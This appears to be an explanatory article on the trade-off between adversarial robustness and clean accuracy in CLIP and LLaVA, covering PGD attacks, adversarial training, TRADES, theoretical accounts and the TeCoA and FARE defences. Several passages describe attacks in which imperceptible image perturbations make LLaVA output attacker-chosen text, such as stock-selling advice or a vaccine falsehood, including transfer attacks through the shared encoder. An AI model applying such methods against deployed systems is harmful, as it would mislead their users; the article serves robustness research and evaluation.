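# The trade-off between adversarial robustness and clean accuracy in multimodal models, and how defences are measured fairly

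## What do clean accuracy and adversarial robustness mean for a multimodal model?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model fail. A perturbed photograph can look unchanged to a person but make the model name the wrong object, write a false caption or repeat a sentence the attacker picked. Multimodal models, which combine images with text or other inputs, share this weakness with image classifiers.

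Clean accuracy is a model's performance on unaltered inputs. Robust accuracy is its performance on inputs that a stated attack has altered within a stated limit. The trade-off is that defences that raise robust accuracy often lower clean accuracy. For tasks with no single right answer, the task's usual score replaces accuracy. For captioning, this is mostly CIDEr, which compares the model's caption with captions written by people and can exceed 100.

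### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Much of the research concerns CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021, and models built on it. CLIP consists of two encoders, which are neural networks that turn an input into a vector (a list of numbers). One encoder takes images and the other takes text, and their vectors have the same length, so a user can compare an image with a sentence. The comparison uses the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

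Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both encoders together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. A batch of N images and N texts allows N² pairings, of which only N are real. Training raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, so the encoders had to match each image to its own text among 32,768 candidates.

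The procedure needs no list of classes, yet a classifier comes out of it. To sort photographs into K classes, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", runs the texts through the text encoder, and picks the class whose vector lies closest to the image's:

$$\hat{y}(x)=\arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)$$

Here φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder and t_k the text for class k. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has not been trained on the dataset in question. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. The class vectors stay fixed while the model is in use, so an attacker who can alter only the image can change only the image's vector.

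### From CLIP to LLaVA

A multimodal language model writes text about an image instead of choosing from a list. LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) is the usual test case, partly because its construction is so simple. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took CLIP's image encoder, which in this role goes by the name of vision encoder, and multiplied its output Z by a trainable matrix W:

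$$H = W \cdot Z$$

The vectors in H have the same length as the language model's word vectors, so the model can process them alongside the user's question as though they were extra words. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version, LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and switched to a CLIP encoder for images of 336 by 336 pixels. That encoder, a variant of ViT-L/14, divides the image into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The connecting network converts each vector to 5,120 numbers in the configuration described in *X-LLaVA* (2024), a paper on a bilingual relative of the model.

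Training the original LLaVA took two stages. The first adjusted only W, on 595,000 captioned images. The second adjusted W and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The vision encoder stayed frozen in both. This matters a lot for security because the language model receives the picture only through CLIP's vectors, and anyone can download the encoder that produces them.

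### When an image counts as adversarial

Take an image x with correct label y. An altered image z is adversarial for CLIP if it meets two conditions, which Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, write in essentially this form:

$$\arg\max_{k}\ \cos\big(\phi(z),\psi(t_k)\big)\neq y \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

An attack succeeds if the prediction is wrong and no pixel value has changed by more than ε, the perturbation budget. The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any pixel value. The attacker may change every pixel, as long as each change stays within the limit. Zero change is also within the limit, so an image the model already gets wrong counts against robust accuracy too, and the true robust accuracy can therefore never exceed the clean accuracy.

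Image files usually store colours as values from 0 to 255, so attack budgets are written as fractions of 255. A budget of 2/255 lets the attacker shift each value by up to two steps, which is under 1% of the range. Schlarmann and colleagues call such changes completely imperceptible, but say a user paying close attention could notice something at 4/255.

The next common budget, 8/255, is about 3% of the range, so a careful viewer is even more likely to see the change. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) uses it as the stronger test for LLaVA. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard whose standard budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, and 4/255 for ImageNet. The leaderboard's budgets are meant to be small enough that the correct label stays the same, which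 is a weaker requirement than invisibility.

Real attackers don't have to obey a limit on how much each pixel can change. They can put a sticker on a road sign or rotate the picture. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the pixel limit is a poor match for real threats, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails even under this limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

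Such a small change can matter because the similarities that CLIP compares can be close together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of a cat" and 0.23 to "a photo of a dog". CLIP multiplies similarities by a learned factor before turning them into probabilities. With a factor of 100, the largest that Radford and colleagues allowed, this difference of 0.03 gives the cat caption a probability of 95%.

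An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 values. Put them on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that moving any one of them by an amount d changes the cat's lead by 0.00005 × d, upwards or downwards depending on the direction of the move. A single value moved by 2/255 then shifts the lead by less than a millionth. But the attacker moves all of them, each in the direction that hurts:

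$$150{,}528 \times \tfrac{2}{255} \times 0.00005 \approx 0.059$$

The cat's lead falls from 0.030 to −0.029. The cat might now score 0.231 and the dog 0.260, and the model assigns about 95% probability to the dog. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the lead by only about 0.00015, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. At 1/255 the attacker removes only 0.0295 and the cat barely keeps its lead, so this image is robust at 1/255 but not at 2/255. Real CLIP models tend to fail at smaller budgets than this example. The survey *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that CLIP's predictions collapse at a budget of 1/255.

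### Finding the perturbation, and training against it

Each pixel's effect is constant in the toy example, but in a neural network it changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to take small steps and recalculate the direction after each one. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the reference attack for image classifiers. PGD works as follows.

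1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Run the image through the model and compute the loss, a number that is high when the correct answer gets a low probability.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The model's weights stay as they are.
4. Move every value by a fixed step α in the harmful direction.
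5. Pull back to the limit any value that has moved further than ε from the original.
6. Return to step 2, for as many rounds as the attacker can afford.

In symbols, with Π for the pulling back and sgn for the sign of the gradient:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, in steps of α = 2. A pixel value of 100 can therefore rise to at most 108. If the random start moves it to 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 105, then 107. The next step would take it to 109, so it is clipped to 108. APGD, a common refinement of this attack, adjusts the step size automatically.

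The same method works on LLaVA with a different loss. Malik and colleagues use the negative log-probability of the correct answer, summed over the tokens (words or pieces of words) the model has to produce. The gradient passes back from the answer through the language model, the connecting layer and the vision encoder to the pixels.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that make it small after the attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

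$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on each batch and updates the weights on the perturbed images. With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, each weight update needs about eight passes through the network instead of one.

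Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. On unaltered images, their wider CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. For CLIP, researchers mostly use adversarial fine-tuning, which applies the same objective for a short time to an encoder that is already trained.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's budget is an assumption about capabilities.

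An untargeted attacker tries to cause any wrong output by raising the loss on the correct answer, while a targeted attacker picks an output and lowers the loss on it. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target texts on LLaVA-1.5, including advice to sell one's stocks and a false claim about vaccines, with 25 images for each. They counted an attack as successful only if the exact text appeared in the answer. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, the undefended model produced the target text all 150 times.

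Resisting a targeted attack is much easier than resisting an untargeted one. When one of the group's adversarially fine-tuned encoders replaced CLIP's, the targeted attack failed all 150 times at 2/255. An untargeted attack within the same perturbation limit still cut that model's CIDEr score on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, from 109.9 to 53.6. The targeted result alone therefore overstates the model's robustness.

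The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole system including any defence, and black-box attacks, in which some or all of it is hidden. Malik and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the model's architecture, weights and gradients and lacks only the operations that the user applies to the image before the model processes it, though most readers would expect such an attacker to know far less. Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluations should assume full knowledge, following the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure when everything about it is public except a key that the defender can easily replace. An attack that uses such knowledge to target a particular defence is called adaptive.

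An attacker without access to the target model can compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it also works on the target. This is called a transfer attack. Schlarmann and colleagues computed adversarial images at 4/255 against OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model from LLaVA's but the same CLIP encoder. Those images reduced LLaVA's CIDEr score on COCO from 115.5 to 25.5, while a direct white-box attack reduced it to 3.1. The shared encoder is the most likely explanation for the transfer.

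A failed transfer attack, though, is weak evidence of robustness. For example, LLaVA with the fine-tuned encoder just mentioned scored 115.5 on adversarial images computed against the undefended LLaVA, no worse than on clean photographs. It scored only 31.0 on images computed against the fine-tuned model itself with the same 4/255 budget.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate

True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is intractable in general. An evaluator can only run attacks and count the images that the model still gets right, and some of those will have an adversarial version that the attacks missed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can lower the measurement.

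A model's measured robust accuracy depends on how much effort the attacker makes. Mądry and colleagues tested their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model at a fixed perturbation budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1% under a single-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Multimodal models show the same dependence. Schlarmann and colleagues' targeted attack on LLaVA succeeded much less often with 500 steps than with 10,000.

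Failing to find an adversarial image does not prove that none exists, because the search may have been poor. Some defences distort the gradients that PGD follows, which weakens the search without removing any adversarial images. Carlini and colleagues treat robustness as a negative goal, a claim that no attack works. Such a claim becomes credible only as serious attempts to refute it fail. Fixed sets of attacks, such as the four combined in AutoAttack, make these attempts more uniform but cannot cover every possible attack.

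Certified robustness gives a lower bound on true robust accuracy by proving mathematically that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction on a given share of images. This bound is often far below the true value, particularly for models that were not trained with certification in mind.

The distinction hardly matters for CLIP without any defence. Schlarmann and colleagues measured the ViT-L/14 model on ImageNet, first on unaltered images and then under two forms of APGD with 100 steps each. Its clean accuracy was 74.9%. With perturbations of 2/255, which a viewer cannot see, its robust accuracy was 0.0%, so a stronger attack could not lower it further.

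## Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by about eight percentage points. Most later defences have also reduced clean accuracy, and researchers still disagree about why. Some think the loss is a property of the data, so no classifier could avoid it. Others blame too little training data, networks with too little capacity, or poor training methods. For models like CLIP, the loss may also come from altering the model after its original training. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to quite different expectations for large multimodal models.

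### One strong feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument for an unavoidable cost comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a classification problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature matches the label with probability p, and d further features are almost pure noise with a slight lean towards the label:

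$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01 while the mean stays at 0.03, so the average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is right 95% of the time, so a classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on the weak features.

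Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, which is 0.06 here. Moving each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class shifts its mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class, so the averaging classifier is right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, and a change of 0.06 is too small to flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore scores 95% with or without the attack.

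Could a cleverer classifier get 99% on both? Tsipras and colleagues prove that none can. Any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with ε ≥ 2η. For p = 0.95 the fraction equals 19. A clean accuracy of 99% means δ = 0.01, so robust accuracy is at most 19%. Giving up three points of clean accuracy raises the limit to 76%, and at 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%.

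The 19% limit comes from inputs on which the strong and weak features disagree. On clean data this happens 5% of the time, and the weak features are right. A classifier that may be wrong on only 1% of all inputs can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. After the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong class, so they disagree with the strong feature in the 95% of cases where it is right. In the remaining 5%, both are wrong. The classifier cannot distinguish the attacked disagreements from the clean ones, so it still follows the strong feature in at most a fifth of them, which limits its accuracy under attack to 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

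These results prove that some problems force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but they don't show whether recognising objects in photographs is one of them. One reason to doubt it is that people recognise objects accurately and are rarely fooled by small pixel changes. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps because the models use brittle features that people ignore. A model trained to be robust would have to give up those features and the accuracy they provide.

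### TRADES and the choice of a point on the trade-off

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Natural error is the share of clean inputs the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but an attacker can push across its decision boundary, because they lie within ε of it.

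Their toy example shows how the two parts can conflict. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε, with the label alternating from stripe to stripe. The most accurate classifier makes no natural errors, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere has no boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

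Zhang and colleagues turned the decomposition into a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second compares the model's output on a clean image with its output on the worst perturbed version, without using the correct label. The weight β (written 1/λ by Zhang and colleagues) sets how much the second term counts. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of about 8/255. Boundary error in this table is the difference between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack.

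| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 42.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% | 31.1% |

As β increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. The trade-off also depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points at a perturbation budget of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale.

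These results do not prove that the conflict is inherent, because the decomposition holds for every classifier, including a perfect one whose two errors are both zero.

### Are the classes too close together?

In the striped example, the conflict arises because the classes touch. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes also touch in real image datasets. For each training image, they found the closest image with a different label, measuring distance by the largest difference in any pixel value. The smallest such distance in CIFAR-10 was 0.212 on the 0–1 scale, or about 54 steps out of 255. If an attacker moves two images towards each other by the usual limit of 8 steps each, about 38 steps remain between them. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094, or three times that limit, after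 the researchers excluded three duplicate or noisy images.

Yang and colleagues show that if any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists. It assigns every input to the class with the nearest member. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from every image of another class. After an attack smaller than r, it is less than r from the cats and more than r from the rest, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic. The argument fails for the construction of Tsipras and colleagues only because its noise makes the classes overlap.

 

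This reply is weaker than it looks because the recipe works only if the distance holds for every image that could occur, whereas the measurements cover only the images in the datasets, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. This difference matters a lot when there are many features. Suppose we draw a sample from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues with the numbers used above. Two points of opposite classes will almost always differ by more than 3 in at least one of their 10,000 noisy features, which is fifty times the attacker's 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, although no classifier for that distribution is both 99% accurate and robust.

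The group's training results are better evidence for their view. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 99.8% clean accuracy on its training images and 93.5% under a 10-step PGD attack. On new images the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was therefore both accurate and robust on its training images, but it generalised poorly to new ones.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce memorisation. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES model from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An undefended network scored 96.7% on clean images, so dropout closed only part of the gap in clean accuracy. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and dropout slightly lowered the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training there.

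### How limited data can create the cost

Robust learning may need more examples than standard learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions. They set the noise so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. For a fixed limit on the size of the adversarial perturbation, the number of examples needed to learn a robust classifier grows roughly as √d, and no learning algorithm can do substantially better.

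A classifier learned from one example has a small error in each of its d weights, and an attacker can exploit all these errors at once. The value of √d is about 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel image and 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem does not specify its constants, so these figures show only how the requirement grows with image size.

This explains low robust accuracy but not why clean accuracy falls. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding correctly labelled perturbed examples to the training set can raise clean error, even when there is a predictor with no clean or robust error.

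In a version of their smallest example, a predictor multiplies three features by three weights and adds the results. The true weights are 1, 0 and 1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which fixes the third weight and leaves the other two undetermined. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0, which is correct for the second weight but not the first.

Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1. The first two weights must sum to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are ½ and ½. The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now off by ½. Suppose that the features average zero and vary independently, with variances of 1 for the first and 10 for the second. The expected squared error is then

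$$\text{before: } 1\times 1^2 = 1\qquad\qquad \text{after: } 1\times 0.5^2+10\times 0.5^2 = 2.75$$

Adding a correct example has made the predictor almost three times worse. One more example, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine both weights and bring the error to zero. On this account, robustness lowers accuracy because there is enough data to constrain the model in some directions but not in others.

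Under this account, the loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed with more labelled images. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when images were few, especially on MNIST, but began to reduce it as the training set grew. Both findings could hold if the loss first appears and later shrinks, but neither group had enough images to show how large it would eventually be.

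The extra images need no human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled images, and a second model is then trained for robustness on these images and the original labelled ones. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the loss of clean accuracy in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training at every training-set size they tried. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes the difficulty of robust classification to generalisation and emphasises the amount of training data.

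### Recent theory on capacity

A network may also lack the capacity to represent a boundary that is both accurate and robust. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, remove this limit by allowing a boundary of any shape between two classes. Under some regularity conditions on the data, they prove that if the most accurate boundary is smooth, the best robust boundary lies within a constant times ε of it. If the most accurate boundary has corners, the distance is at most a constant times √ε.

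The result limits how far the boundary moves, not the share of inputs that end up on the wrong side. With finite data, the guarantee also needs a number of examples that grows like (1/ε) to the power Cd, where ε is the perturbation budget, d is the number of dimensions and C is between 1.5 and 3. For C = 2, ε = 0.1 and d = 10, that is on the order of 10²⁰ examples.

By contrast, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds a trade-off. It studies how simplified versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learn to classify from examples in their input. Outside one special case, adversarial training lowers their clean accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. The two theorems are compatible because a small shift in the decision boundary can still reduce accuracy. Both depend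 on assumptions that nobody has verified for photographs.

### What scale has bought on CIFAR-10

Leaderboard results give a more practical test. A late-2020 version of the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10, which uses AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, lists an undefended network at 94.8% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. The model of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.1% and 44.0%, and the best entry, which used extra training data, reached 91.1% and 65.9%. Another entry from the same month as the best one, with the same architecture but no extra data, reached 85.3% and 57.1%. The model trained with extra data was therefore more accurate on both measures, though the two may have differed in other ways.

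By 2024 the best entry, trained partly on 50 million synthetic images, had reached 93.3% clean and 71.1% robust accuracy, according to a copy of the table on Nicholas Carlini's website (*Initial Query*). *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with 300 million synthetic images. Clean and robust accuracy have risen together, which fits the view that much of the early loss of clean accuracy came from limited data and training. Some loss remains, since the best undefended models are close to 100% on clean CIFAR-10 images.

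Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far scaling could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the loss with a formula that, for synthetic images of perfect quality, reads

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their best model used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast is a rough extrapolation across almost nine orders of magnitude.

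Human performance also levels off near 90%. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label, because the attack had made, for example, a horse look like something else. This weakens Raghunathan and colleagues' argument that human vision proves a classifier can be accurate and robust without any trade-off. It is also a problem for the separation argument, which assumes that the original label is correct everywhere within the budget. That assumption fails fairly often at 8/255 on very small images.

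### What each explanation predicts for multimodal models

If robustness necessarily reduces clean accuracy, the accuracy gap should persist however large the model and its training set become. Even a robust CLIP trained on every image on the internet would be less accurate on clean images than an ordinary CLIP of the same size. The gap should also grow with the perturbation budget and be greatest on tasks that depend on faint detail, such as telling similar species apart.

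If limited data, capacity or training causes the trade-off, it should shrink as all of these improve. CLIP is not a fair test of this despite its 400 million image–text pairs, because its original training did not include attacks and adversarial fine-tuning usually uses far fewer images. A fair test would require adversarial training at web scale from the start.

If clean accuracy falls because fine-tuning alters a pretrained model, the loss should depend on which weights change and by how much, and it should be larger on datasets that the fine-tuning did not cover. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links the loss to changes in CLIP's deep layers and most of the robustness to its first few layers, which suggests that part of the loss is avoidable.

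Whether adversarial fine-tuning appears to raise or lower clean accuracy can depend on the model it is compared with. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, fine-tuned CLIP on several datasets and tested each model on the dataset it had trained on. On CIFAR-10, adversarially fine-tuned CLIP had a clean accuracy of 95.9%, which was 7.3 points higher than CLIP without fine-tuning (88.6%) and 1.1 points lower than ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP (97.0%). On Tiny ImageNet, it was 6.8 points higher than CLIP without fine-tuning and 12.7 points lower than ordinarily fine-tuned CLIP.

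Short adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP uses a limited amount of attacked data and changes the pretrained weights. All three explanations predict that clean accuracy will fall after such fine-tuning, so a fall cannot by itself show that robustness must reduce accuracy.

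## How much clean performance does adversarial fine-tuning cost?

Adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP more robust without repeating its original training, but the altered encoder must then work on tasks that were not part of the fine-tuning. Most later methods are compared with TeCoA (2022) and FARE (2024). In the main comparison between these two, average clean accuracy outside the fine-tuning dataset fell by 6 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method and the perturbation budget used in training. These figures are a 2024 baseline, and newer methods have since outperformed both, some with much more data or smaller changes to the encoder.

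### TeCoA trains on attacked images with labels

*Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2022) introduced text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA), which keeps CLIP's text encoder frozen and trains the image encoder to match attacked images with the text of the correct class. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of such defences, explains that the text matters because standard adversarial training breaks the image-text alignment that zero-shot classification depends on.

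TeCoA's loss is the usual classification loss applied to CLIP's similarities. For an image x with label y and K class texts, it is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(y,x)=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t_k))}}$$

The fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct class. This form of the loss leaves out the factor by which CLIP multiplies its similarities. With a factor of 100, the model gives "cat" a probability of 95% for the clean cat photograph from the earlier example, so the loss is about 0.05. After the attack, the probability falls to about 5% and the loss rises to about 3.

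Putting this loss into Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training objective gives the fine-tuned encoder:

$$\phi_{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\phi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_{\text{TeCoA}}(y_i,z)$$

Mao and colleagues report that their approach raised robust accuracy by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which trains a small set of extra inputs instead of the encoder's weights. Fine-tuning worked better when the loss included text, and prompt tuning when it did not.

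### Two reasons why other tasks suffer

Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons why TeCoA damages performance on other tasks. One is that its loss compares each image only with a fixed set of class texts, 1,000 of them when the fine-tuning set is ImageNet. If training moves photographs of two similar car models closer together, the loss does not change as long as both still match the right ImageNet class. CLIP will then be worse at telling those car models apart.

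The other reason is that cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) point the same way, so they have the same similarity to every text and the same TeCoA loss. Training can therefore change the length of an image's vector without affecting the loss. This does no harm in zero-shot classification, but multimodal language models use image vectors without first scaling them to a standard length, so their inputs can be unlike any they were trained on.

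The second reason applies only indirectly to LLaVA. TeCoA's loss acts on one summary vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA reads many vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer. Changes in those vectors could harm LLaVA, but the length of the summary vector is only indirect evidence of such changes. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that retraining the layer that connects the encoder to the language model might repair this kind of damage. Retraining that layer would not help with the missing class texts, however.

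### FARE keeps the original embedding

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) needs neither labels nor texts. The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, written φ_Org, and trains a second copy so that its vector for an attacked image stays close to the original vector for the clean image:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

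The bars with a 2 denote the straight-line distance between two vectors. PGD searches for the image z whose vector lies farthest from the original one, and training pulls that vector back. The clean image is also within the budget, so the loss is at least the square of the distance its own vector has moved. Lowering the loss therefore limits the change in clean images' vectors as well as the effect of the attack.

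Staying close to the original vector also preserves the similarities to text. For any image x and any text t, Schlarmann and colleagues prove that

$$\big|\cos(\phi_{\text{FT}}(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\text{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\min\!\Big(\tfrac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\|_2},\tfrac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)\|_2}\Big)\big\|\phi_{\text{FT}}(x)-\phi_{\text{Org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

To prove the bound, we scale both image vectors to length 1, which doesn't change their cosines with any text. The similarity to a text then changes by no more than the distance between the scaled vectors. That distance is at most the sum of two terms, one from the movement of the vector and one from the change in its length. Each term is at most the distance between the unscaled vectors divided by the vector's length, which gives the factor of 2.

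If the cat photograph has a vector of length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.05, each similarity can change by at most 2/10 × 0.05 = 0.01. The cat's score falls from 0.26 to 0.25 at worst and the dog's rises from 0.23 to 0.24 at most, so the cat still scores higher. The same limit holds for every text, including those not used in training. If the vector moves by 0.1, each score can change by 0.02, and the cat is no longer guaranteed to score higher.

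In practice, fine-tuning moves an encoder's output vectors much further than this. On clean ImageNet images, the average squared distance from the original vector was 32.7 for a FARE encoder trained at 2/255, or a distance of about 5.7. At that distance, the theorem limits the change in similarity to 0.01 only if the vectors are longer than 1,100, and they are probably far shorter. The theorem explains why the loss is a sensible choice, but the evidence for FARE has to come from measured accuracy.

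The same measurement for TeCoA gave 236.9, so TeCoA moved the vectors of clean images further than a 4/255 attack moved FARE's (103.9). This fits the claim that TeCoA distorts the embedding, but we would expect FARE to do well here because its training minimises exactly this distance.

### What the two methods cost on average

Schlarmann and colleagues chose CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder because LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo both use it. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet for two epochs (passes through the dataset), with ten PGD steps per image and a perturbation budget of 2/255 or 4/255. This took about 28 million passes over single images, about 0.2% of the nearly 13 billion in CLIP's original training. They trained TeCoA the same way, so the two methods differ mainly in the loss.

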